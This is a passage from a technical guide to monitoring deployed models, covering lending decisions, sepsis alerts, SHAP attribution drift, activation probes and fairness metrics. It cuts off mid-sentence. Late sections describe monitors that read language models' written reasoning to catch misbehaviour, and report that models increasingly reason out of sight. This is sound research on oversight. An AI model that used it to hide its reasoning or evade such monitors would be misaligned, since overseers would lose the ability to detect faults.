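The shop could learn from aggregate analysis that complaints about late refunds are rising, but it needs individual records to identify the customer who was paid twice. Those records may contain more than the conversation. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. If the shop stores everything its agent retrieves, the trace store becomes a second copy of its customer records, possibly open to engineers who can't access the original.

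Removing names and numbers before storage helps protect customers' privacy, but software misses some of them, and the details a customer gives can identify her even without her name. Removal can also destroy evidence. If the software replaces every order number with the same placeholder, nobody can tell a double refund from two refunds to different customers. Giving each order number its own consistent code avoids this, though anyone who can match the codes to orders can still identify the customers.

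The shop could keep operational data for every run and, for every refund, the coded order number and amount, which its payment system holds anyway. It could store full text only for runs that break a rule and for a random 1%, restrict who may read it, and delete it after 30 days unless the law requires longer storage. Without the random sample, the stored text would contain only faults that the shop already knows how to detect. The drawback of deleting the text is that if a customer complains after two months about what the agent told her, the shop will probably have no record of the conversation.

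## Decisions and their outcomes

A prediction log might show that the lender's model gave an applicant a 12% risk of default. The lender's software declines anyone at 10% or above, but a loan officer may have approved her anyway, and the log of scores would look the same either way. To know what happened to her, the lender needs a decision record:

| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
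| Model version | 3.2 | Whether a change in decisions began with a new model |
| Score | 0.12 | How close the case was |
| Threshold | 0.10 | Whether management has moved the cutoff |
| Rule applied | Decline at or above the threshold | Whether some other rule settled the case |
| Recommendation | Decline | What the officer saw |
| Officer's action | Approve | What the applicant got |
| Override and reason | Yes: new, better-paid job | What the officer knew that the model didn't |
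| Outcome | Repaid | Whether the override turned out well |

Lenders can easily record an override without the reason for it, but they will want that reason later. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who turn people down because of a court judgment that the model does not use. The accepted borrowers then differ from the declined applicants in a way that the features can't explain, which makes it harder to correct for the selection. A lender that has documented every change of model and policy can make this correction more easily.

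Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record how doctors respond to a risk score. Even with better software, a surgeon who has looked at a score may be unable to say how much it influenced the decision to operate.

### Approvals, alerts, overrides and appeals

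The approval rate is the share of applications that the lender approves, here 60%. If it falls to 55%, the cause could be a change in the applicants, the model or the cutoff. The lender can test whether the cutoff is the cause by applying last month's cutoff to this month's scores. Even if the rate holds steady, the lender may be approving different kinds of applicants.

The alert rate is the share of cases that a model flags for staff. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a model made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer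 patients, which alone would have raised the share to 14%. The number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so the extra alerts may have been right.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject. In one hospital's emergency department, doctors overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. Junior doctors overrode alerts more often than senior ones (64% against 56%). The alerts did not come from a risk model, so the figure is only a rough guide to how doctors treat predictions.

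An override also doesn't mean the model was wrong. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* often dismissed Epic's alerts because they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, so even a correct alert was of no use to them.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may be approving recommendations without thinking. Suppose loan officers judge 200 applications before seeing the model's recommendations, and disagree with the model on 50. After seeing its recommendations, they change their minds on 45. The decision log would show five overrides, a rate of 2.5%, which looks like near-perfect agreement. The lender would have to record the officers' first judgements, for at least a sample of applications, to find out how often they simply follow the model.

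The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes. If 100 of the 4,000 declined applicants appeal and reviewers reverse 40 of the decisions, the reversal rate is 40%, and 1% of all refusals are reversed. Neither figure is the lender's error rate, because people with proof of a mistake are more likely to appeal and many others may not know that they can. Reviewers who see the original score may also defer to it.

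### Outcomes that nobody sees

Of the 6,000 applicants the lender approved, 300 defaulted, so 95% of its decisions to lend turned out well. It has no such figure for the 4,000 it declined. If 85% of them would have repaid, the lender refused 3,400 good borrowers, and none of these refusals affects any metric based on outcomes. Only 63% of all 10,000 decisions would then have been right in hindsight. If 40% of the declined applicants would have repaid, the figure would be 81%, but the lender's records would be the same.

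These 3,400 refusals were wrong only in hindsight. The lender couldn't tell these applicants from the 600 who would have defaulted, and with a default rate of 15% it might have lost money by lending to all 4,000.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to a 2017 machine-learning paper, and a closely related problem in medicine to 1983. In the medical problem, a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors confirm the disease only in selected patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers a harder case, in which treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a neurological patient's recovery. Experts can only give an opinion on what would have happened under a different decision.

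Kozodoi and colleagues had unusually good evidence on the outcomes of people a lender would normally refuse, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, roughly 73–84% of loans to the people it declined would have gone bad. On that estimate, most refusals were justified, unlike in the example above, but a lender without a random sample could not have known that.

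The random loans also made it possible to test evaluation methods that don't use such loans. Evaluating a model on accepted borrowers alone gave an error of 0.12 in AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. Reweighting the accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants did no better, with an error of 0.13. Reweighting can't supply information about kinds of applicant the lender never accepts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) similarly argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

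Kozodoi and colleagues developed a method that reduced the error to 0.01. It includes the declined applicants, repeatedly assigns them outcomes at random according to their estimated risk, and averages the results. Its accuracy depends on those risk estimates, though in simulations using even poor estimates was better than ignoring the declined applicants.

### Predictions that change outcomes

Hospitals often have the reverse problem, because they see outcomes after their staff have changed them. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, and treatment prevents this in half of those 40. Another 10 patients deteriorate among the 900 the model didn't flag.

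| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Measured precision | 40% | 20% |
| Measured recall | 80% | 67% |

Of the 100 patients the model flagged, 40 would have deteriorated without treatment. Treatment saved 20 of them, so the records count only the other 20 as correct predictions, and measured precision is 20%. If treatment had saved 90% of the 40, measured precision would have fallen to 4%. It would also be 20% if the treatment were useless and a worse model had flagged only 20 patients who were going to deteriorate. Precision alone therefore can't distinguish a successful programme from a failing one.

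Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. Let $P(D\mid A)$ be the measured precision, $P(A)$ the share of patients with an alert, and $\Delta$ the share of all patients whom the alerts saved from deteriorating. The precision that the model would have had if nobody had acted is

$$P(D\mid A)+\frac{\Delta}{P(A)}=0.20+\frac{0.02}{0.10}=0.40$$

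$\Delta$ is difficult to estimate because nobody can see which patients would have deteriorated. The formula also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. That assumption fails if doctors are reassured by the absence of an alert and watch a patient less closely.

Retraining can make matters worse. Chislett and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, which predicts a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Doctors prescribe statins to patients with high scores, and some of those patients avoid both conditions as a result. A new model trained on their records would learn that people like them are at low risk, and future patients might not get statins.

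Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model predicted a readmission (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

### Random exceptions and control groups

The lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would normally decline, or 80 people a month. If 85% of them repay, about 12 will default. With a loss of $3,000 on each default and a profit of $300 on each good loan, the exceptions would cost about $15,600 a month. After a year, the lender would know the default rate among the applicants it normally declines, to within about 2.3 percentage points.

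Borrowers can be harmed too, because a default can damage their credit record. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans defaulted. A lender can exclude the riskiest applicants from the experiment, but it then learns nothing about them.

The hospital's equivalent is a control group of patients whose scores it calculates but whose alerts it withholds. If it withholds alerts for a random 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients, about 40 of them will deteriorate, and the hospital learns both the model's true precision and how much the alerts help. But 20 of those 40 would have been fine if a doctor had seen the alert. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, find that evaluations without experimental data need strong assumptions, give only a best case or don't measure anything meaningful.

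Chislett and colleagues nevertheless argue that such groups are generally necessary, because without them a retrained model may underestimate the risk for some patients, as in the statin example. Patients in the group still get ordinary care. Drawing them at random gives the most representative data, but asking each of them for consent would probably make the data less representative, since volunteers differ from other patients. Withholding scores from whole hospitals treats everyone at the same hospital alike, but it makes care depend on where people live.

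The objection gets stronger as a model becomes part of normal care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) accepts that in some settings no patient may go without a score, and concludes that those hospitals will have to accept a worse model. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't serve as a substitute control group. To limit the drawbacks of a holdout, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes periodically setting aside a batch of cases to test whether acting on the predictions changes outcomes.

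In a staged rollout, the hospital introduces the model one ward at a time, in random order, and the wards still waiting act as the control group. Doctors don't lose alerts they already rely on. The comparison ends when the last ward joins, so it cannot detect a later decline.

Causal adjustment doesn't require withholding predictions or treatment. Analysts use ordinary records to estimate how much a treatment helps, comparing treated and untreated patients who are otherwise similar. This works only if the records contain everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors tend to treat the patients who look sicker, but the records don't show how sick they looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. Analysts also need some patients whom the model flagged but doctors didn't treat, and there are fewer of these when the model is more accurate and doctors trust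 it more. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses simulations to examine how over-trust can delay the detection of a failing model.

Feng and colleagues compared several monitors in simulations of a model that predicts readmissions. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes among the slowest. The most sensitive of the other monitors checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as when treatment was randomised. Hospitals may therefore be able to monitor some models without randomising treatment, if their records include the factors that determine who gets treated.

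### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The researchers attributed part of the gap between their results and Epic's to different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision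 Support* pooled three studies and found a similar average AUROC of 0.65, so the result was not unique to Michigan.

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and was right about 843 of them, a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the 843 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to look into 38 flagged hospitalizations for each one in which the alert could have corrected a delay. In later research, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before a patient's first treatment or tests. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which may help explain why so few alerts could have corrected a delay.

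In 2022, Epic released an updated model that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at nine hospitals in four health systems. They set the threshold separately at each health system so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases.

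| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The update is a clear improvement on the old model, which had a precision of 7–14% when run silently on the same patients. The thresholds show why one hospital can't copy another's settings. Each visit is counted once in these figures. If every score above the threshold counted as a separate alert, staff would have to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

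The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model has no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model found about 42% of all cases.

The alerts may also have affected the outcomes. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the update, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old model had been sending alerts before then, so the earlier rates were subject to the same effect. The comparison may also favour the new model, because only its alerts reached doctors after the update. Early treatment, however, may have lowered the measured accuracy by preventing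 some of the organ damage that the definition of sepsis requires.

Counting alerts would have given hospitals useful warning in 2020. Across the 24 hospitals in the COVID-19 study, the share of patients with an alert was 9–10% in each of the eight weeks before the first cases and 15% in the third week of the outbreak. The University of Michigan paused its alerts about a week later, after nurses complained that there were too many. An alarm set at 12% might have prompted a review before the complaints, though Michigan's own rate may have moved differently from the average.

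If a hospital recorded the time of each alert, the time of the first antibiotic or culture order, and the time and reason for any dismissal, it could count each month how many alerts came before a doctor had acted. In the 2021 data, 660 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged received antibiotics in time. Without such records, one can't tell whether the alerts prompted the antibiotics or came after the doctor had ordered them. A hospital that kept them could have noticed within months if most of its correct alerts gave doctors no new information.

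Even complete records would not have shown whether the alerts saved lives, because that requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors saw no alerts. The 2026 study did not measure the effect on deaths. The researchers would have liked to test both models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

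## Explanations and internal signals

Later research on Epic's first sepsis model suggested that it relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital could have looked for this if it had stored an explanation with each score. For predictive models, the usual explanation is a set of feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. An operator can store them with predictions to investigate particular cases, or track statistics such as each feature's average contribution per month. Either could count as "interpretability output", which 28% of respondents to the 2022 survey said they monitored.

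### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. The formula comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the lender's model used only two features, the debt ratio and the payment history. Its average prediction is 10%, and it gives our applicant 7%. If SHAP takes only her debt ratio and averages over other applicants' payment histories, the prediction is 13%. If it takes only her payment history and averages over debt ratios, the prediction is 6%. The contribution of each feature depends on which one SHAP adds first, so it averages over both orders:

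| Order | Debt ratio | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 10% to 13%: +3 points | 13% to 7%: −6 points |
| Payment history first | 6% to 7%: +1 point | 10% to 6%: −4 points |
| Average (the attribution) | +2 points | −5 points |

For $p$ features, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\right]$$

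Here $N$ is the set of all features, $T$ ranges over every group of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(T)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $T$ are known. The lender's 20 features give about half a million such groups for each feature, so software usually approximates the sum. For models built from decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP is much faster.

The two attributions add up to −3 points, the gap between 10% and 7%. They describe the model's calculation and give no evidence that the calculation is right. If the applicant's true risk were 11%, her attributions would be the same.

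### Attribution drift in Amazon's Model Monitor

Amazon's Model Monitor, the service that checks inputs in hourly batches, added attribution monitoring in December 2020, a year after its launch. As Nigenda and colleagues describe it, the service ranks the features by their overall attribution in the live data and compares this ranking with the one in the training data. The comparison uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let $f_i$ be the feature in place $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data. Then

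$$NDCG=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The divisor $\log_2(i+1)$ is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third, so changes near the top count most. Suppose three features have training attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Ranking in live data | Numerator | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.789 | 1.00 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.5 + 0.2/1.58 + 0.3/2 = 0.776 | 0.98 |
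| Top two swapped | 0.3 + 0.5/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.715 | 0.91 |
| Reversed | 0.2 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.5/2 = 0.639 | 0.81 |

The service raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. In this example, the second most important feature could overtake the first without triggering an alert. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives an example with a larger change in ranking. A college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank, and reversing their order gives an NDCG of 0.69.

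The score is low there because the training attributions are so unequal. If they were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, a complete reversal would still score 0.97. The live attributions affect the score only through their order. If they went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the model would depend almost entirely on one feature, but the NDCG would still be 1. The service also publishes each feature's overall SHAP value, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, so a customer can detect such a change by monitoring the features separately.

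Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but the company plans no new features. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the same date for SageMaker Clarify, the companion service that computes the attributions. Amazon recommends open-source tools instead. AWS's migration guide, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, states that these tools can detect attribution drift. It gives instructions for replacing the checks on data quality, accuracy and bias, but none for attributions. Customers who want to keep monitoring attributions may have to build those checks themselves.

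### What a change in attributions can reveal

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula reduces to

$$\phi_j=a_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the weight the model gives the feature, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $\mu_j$ is the average value. If the weight on the debt ratio is 0.2, the average ratio is 0.15 and the applicant's is 0.25, the attribution is 0.2 × 0.10, or two percentage points. If new applicants' debt ratios are 0.05 higher on average, the average attribution rises by one point. A feature with a weight of zero always gets an attribution of zero, however much it drifts.

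Monitoring attributions is therefore close to monitoring inputs, with each input weighted by how much the model uses it. It also misses concept drift, so the attributions would not reveal the extra defaults after the rise in rents.

The weighting can still be useful. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compared tests of inputs, predictions and SHAP values on simulated data. In one simulation, a model had learned to predict the product of two unrelated features. The researchers then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between the features without changing either one's distribution. With 50,000 records from each period, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected no difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60) but did detect one in the SHAP values of both (p-values below $10^{-147}$). A test that compared whole input records also detected the change. In another simulation,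 the researchers shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome. The input test detected the shift, while the predictions and SHAP values showed no significant change.

Mougan and colleagues also propose a detector that examines all the attributions together. It is a second classifier, trained to tell explanations of familiar records from explanations of new ones. If it does no better than chance, the model is treating the new records much like the old. If it does better, its weights indicate which features have changed their influence. They tried this on a model that used 2014 Californian census data to predict whether someone's commute was longer than 20 minutes. Among the places they tested with 2018 data, California was the most similar to the original and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status.

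None of this shows whether the model has become less accurate. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is the sum of two features, and the model adds them. At first, one feature lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. Later they swap ranges. The attributions change completely, but the model is as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept drift or predict a loss of performance.

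### Whether explanations give early warning

Attributions can change before a model fails if the model has two ways of reaching the right answer. For example, a lender's model might recognise risky applicants from either their debts or their late payments. If the debt data gradually become less useful, the model may depend more on late payments while its predictions remain good. It fails only when the late-payment data deteriorate too.

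In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) simulated drift in models that classify small networks. Each model was supposed to give a set of possible answers that contained the right one 90% of the time. In 130-step simulations of four kinds of gradual drift, a monitor of the explanations typically raised an alarm 8 to 14.5 steps before the model broke that guarantee. The result for one of the four kinds is weaker evidence, because the researchers added a second signal after the original monitor raised its alarm 14 steps too late.

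The warning depended on the model having a fallback. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 remained accurate enough without the pattern that was going to fade. In one test, the alarm came a median of 20.5 steps before failure for these models, but typically after failure for the other 12. An operator can check for a fallback before release, but needs labelled data and a good guess about what will deteriorate.

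Input checks did at least as well as the explanation signals in these simulations. When Szandala and Raczkowski set every method to avoid false alarms on a harmless change, a simple comparison of the networks' structure gave 8 steps' warning and the main explanation signal gave 3. That signal also missed a change in the background connections that broke the guarantee in all 30 runs. The second signal detected this change in 29 runs but was more prone to false alarms.

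They then tested the method on a model that classified real Bitcoin transactions as licit or illicit. The main explanation signal gave 27 steps' warning of gradual drift that the researchers had added, with no false alarms in 15 stable runs. The only real harmful event in the data was the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, and the monitors gave no warning of it. No one has yet tested this method on harmful drift that arose gradually and naturally.

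### Stable explanations, worse predictions

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, examined the opposite problem, in which a model gets worse but its explanations stay much the same. They added random noise to several data sets, including records of household spending, credit and crime, and compared the top features by SHAP value before and after. These four results show that the evidence is mixed. AUROC again measures how well each model ranks cases.

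| Data and model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending, random forest | 87.0% | 87.0% | Same, in the same order |
| Household spending, boosted trees | 85.4% | 79.5% | Same, in the same order |
| Synthetic data, random forest | 94.7% | 84.6% | Same, in the same order |
| Crime, random forest | 90.2% | 81.1% | Only one in common |

The stable explanations in the first row were not misleading, because the model ranked people as well as before. The SHAP ranking did fail in the second and third rows. In the last row, it changed along with the model's performance.

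Zafar and colleagues also added noise to age and race in COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending. In the stronger version of this test, the share of people wrongly classified as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features by SHAP value before or after the change, so monitoring only the top five could not reveal its role. This is a good reason not to rely on a short ranking, but it is weaker evidence against Mougan and colleagues' detector, which uses the full distribution of attributions.

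The proposed remedy, FMMO, combines SHAP rankings with an input drift test, a performance estimate and a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model. It raises an alert if any of them changes enough, and it did so in all 22 tests, including the one in the first row of the table, where performance was unchanged. A monitor that always raised an alert would have had the same result, and the researchers acknowledge that they need tests in which no alert is due. Without such tests, it is also unclear how far the tree was responding to harmful drift, because small changes in data can produce a noticeably different tree.

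### Explaining the loss instead of the prediction

An engineer who gets an alert needs to know which change to fix. Decker and colleagues argue that ordinary attributions are poorly suited to this, because a model can depend heavily on a feature and still perform well when that feature changes. As described earlier, they match each new record to a similar old one to estimate how much performance has fallen. They then restore the old values of different groups of features and use the SHAP formula to divide the estimated drop among the features.

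To test this, they measured how well each feature's score correlated with the improvement in the model's predictions when that feature was repaired. On four collections of images with eight kinds of damage, such as fog or specks on the lens, the average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.82. Comparing ordinary attributions before and after the damage gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.32. The new method also did well on a speech model trained only on men's voices. As the share of women in the test recordings rose, it assigned more of the loss to the frequencies that distinguish women's voices from men's.

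The results were much weaker on tabular data, which is closer to the lender's case. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. In seven of eight tests, the correlation between the column's score and the actual loss was 0.12 or lower. Ordinary attributions did no better, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.10. The new method would also miss the extra defaults after a rise in rents, because it relies on matching.

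*DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values for a similar purpose in supply-chain forecasting, to find the cause of drift and decide how to respond. This may be a better use for attributions than triggering alerts. Once another measure has shown that the forecasts are getting worse, a harmless change in attributions takes some of an engineer's time but does not trigger unnecessary retraining.

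### The cost and use of stored explanations

Recording inputs and outputs adds little computing load. Nigenda and colleagues measured changes of less than 1% in processor and memory use. Computing attributions can add much more, because many methods run the model repeatedly for each explanation. If one explanation takes 1,000 runs, explaining the lender's 10,000 monthly applications takes 10 million runs. That may be practical for a small model, and the lender can explain a random sample if it only wants monthly averages. For individual cases, it can compute explanations on request if it has kept the features, the model version and the reference data that SHAP uses for its averages.

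Keeping the reference data fixed also makes the attributions easier to compare. In the linear example, an update that raised the reference average for the debt ratio from 0.15 to 0.20 would cut the applicant's attribution from two points to one, with no change in her application or the model. Some methods also add random variation. Zafar and colleagues chose TreeSHAP over LIME, another popular method, because LIME's explanations can differ from one run to the next. An operator can compare several ordinary months to measure how much attributions normally vary, and set the alert threshold accordingly.

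*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an interview study, found that organisations mostly used explanations to help engineers debug models, and less often to inform the people the models affected. More recent surveys don't show whether this has changed, because they count how many practitioners monitor or prioritise explanations but don't cover who reads the stored explanations or what those readers do as a result.

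Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, also uses the records to compare the attributions of different social groups, in the same way as those of different periods. If a classifier can predict a person's group from an explanation, the model is using the features differently for the two groups. The comparison might reveal such a difference even when approval rates are similar.

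### Classifiers that read activations

A language model has no short list of features like the lender's 20. Its operators can instead look at its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something in these numbers, such as a request for help with fraud. If $h$ is the list of activations, the simplest kind of probe calculates

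$$P(\text{fraud})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are settings learned from labelled examples and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model computes $h$ anyway, so the extra cost of such a probe is small.

Probes can sometimes recover information that a reply leaves out or gets wrong. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) summarises work at the University of California, Berkeley, on probes that extract simple statements, such as that a person named Greg is a nurse. The team trained the probes on sentences with a fixed pattern, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests involving gender bias, deliberately planted faults and malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, the probes' statements were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers. These were research tests, so they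 don't show how often such probes would raise false alarms on customers' conversations.

As with an LLM judge, most of a probe's flags are likely to be false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a company's million daily conversations involve fraud, and a probe flags 90 of these along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1,090 conversations, and only 8% of them would involve fraud, which is too few to justify blocking every flagged customer. But the company could send the flagged conversations to an LLM judge, which would then have to check only about one in 900 conversations.

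Probes also require access to the model's internals. A company that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually sees only the text, so it depends on the supplier to run any probes. Activations can mean different things in different models, so someone has to retest each probe, and probably retrain it, when the model changes.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply or act. A person or an LLM judge can read this text if the operator has access to it. In the kettle example, the trace showed that the shop's agent had requested the same refund twice. The written reasoning might also show why, for example that the agent took the timeout to mean the first request had failed.

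Sisodia also summarises a 2025 OpenAI study that used 13 tests to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from written reasoning. Each monitor's score was the share of misbehaviour it caught multiplied by the share of acceptable behaviour it let through. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and passes 95% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be false in practice.

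In nearly all settings, monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and asking the model follow-up questions helped. An operator could sometimes get similar ability and easier monitoring from a smaller model that reasoned for longer, though this took more computing. The study found that the amount of reinforcement learning then used to train leading models had not made their reasoning much harder to monitor.

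Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore still worth checking, but finding nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that a run was sound. The shop would still need to compare its agent's refunds with its payment records.

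## Fairness metrics on live data

The lender can store the prediction and explanation for a single applicant, but it has to compare groups to find out whether its model disadvantages one of them. Only 13% of respondents to the 2022 survey said they monitored for this. The comparison is simple to calculate, but many groups are small, and the lender often doesn't know which applicants belong to them.

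### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 600 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 720 | 480 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 |
| Would default and get a loan | 10 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 73% | 52% |

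The demographic parity difference is the gap between the approval rates:

$$P(\text{approved}\mid A)-P(\text{approved}\mid B)=0.73-0.52=0.21$$

The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, here 0.52/0.73, or 0.71. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, traces the usual threshold for this ratio to the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process harms a group. Researchers also use the rule outside hiring, though US credit law hasn't adopted it.

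The equal opportunity difference compares only qualified people, in this case those who would repay:

$$P(\text{approved}\mid \text{would repay},A)-P(\text{approved}\mid \text{would repay},B)=0.80-0.80=0$$

The same decisions therefore fail the four-fifths rule but have a perfect equal opportunity score. The results differ because the groups have different default rates. To approve 73% of group B while still approving 80% of its good borrowers, the lender would have to lend to 250 of the 400 people who would default, compared with 10 of 100 in group A. If it instead approved every good borrower in group B, it would still have to lend to 130 people who would default to reach 73%, and it would be approving good borrowers in group A at a lower rate than those in group B. The lender has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because the metrics can't determine that.

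The first two metrics need only decisions and group membership, so the lender can compute them the same day. Equal opportunity also requires ground truth, which takes a year to arrive and is missing for declined applicants. If the lender used only applicants with known outcomes, all of whom were approved, it would calculate a 100% approval rate for good borrowers in both groups. To measure equal opportunity, it needs to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise decline, or estimate whether declined applicants would have repaid.

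A ratio can also improve without anyone benefiting, and an operator who tracks only the ratio would record this as a success. In one of Narla's tests, a model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After software chose a new threshold for each group, the ratio fell to 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of the borrowers had defaulted. The software also optimized a different measure of accuracy, so the fairness constraint may not have caused the whole increase.

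### Small groups and wide margins

In one week, the lender approves 62% of 400 applicants in group A and 55% of 60 in group B. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of

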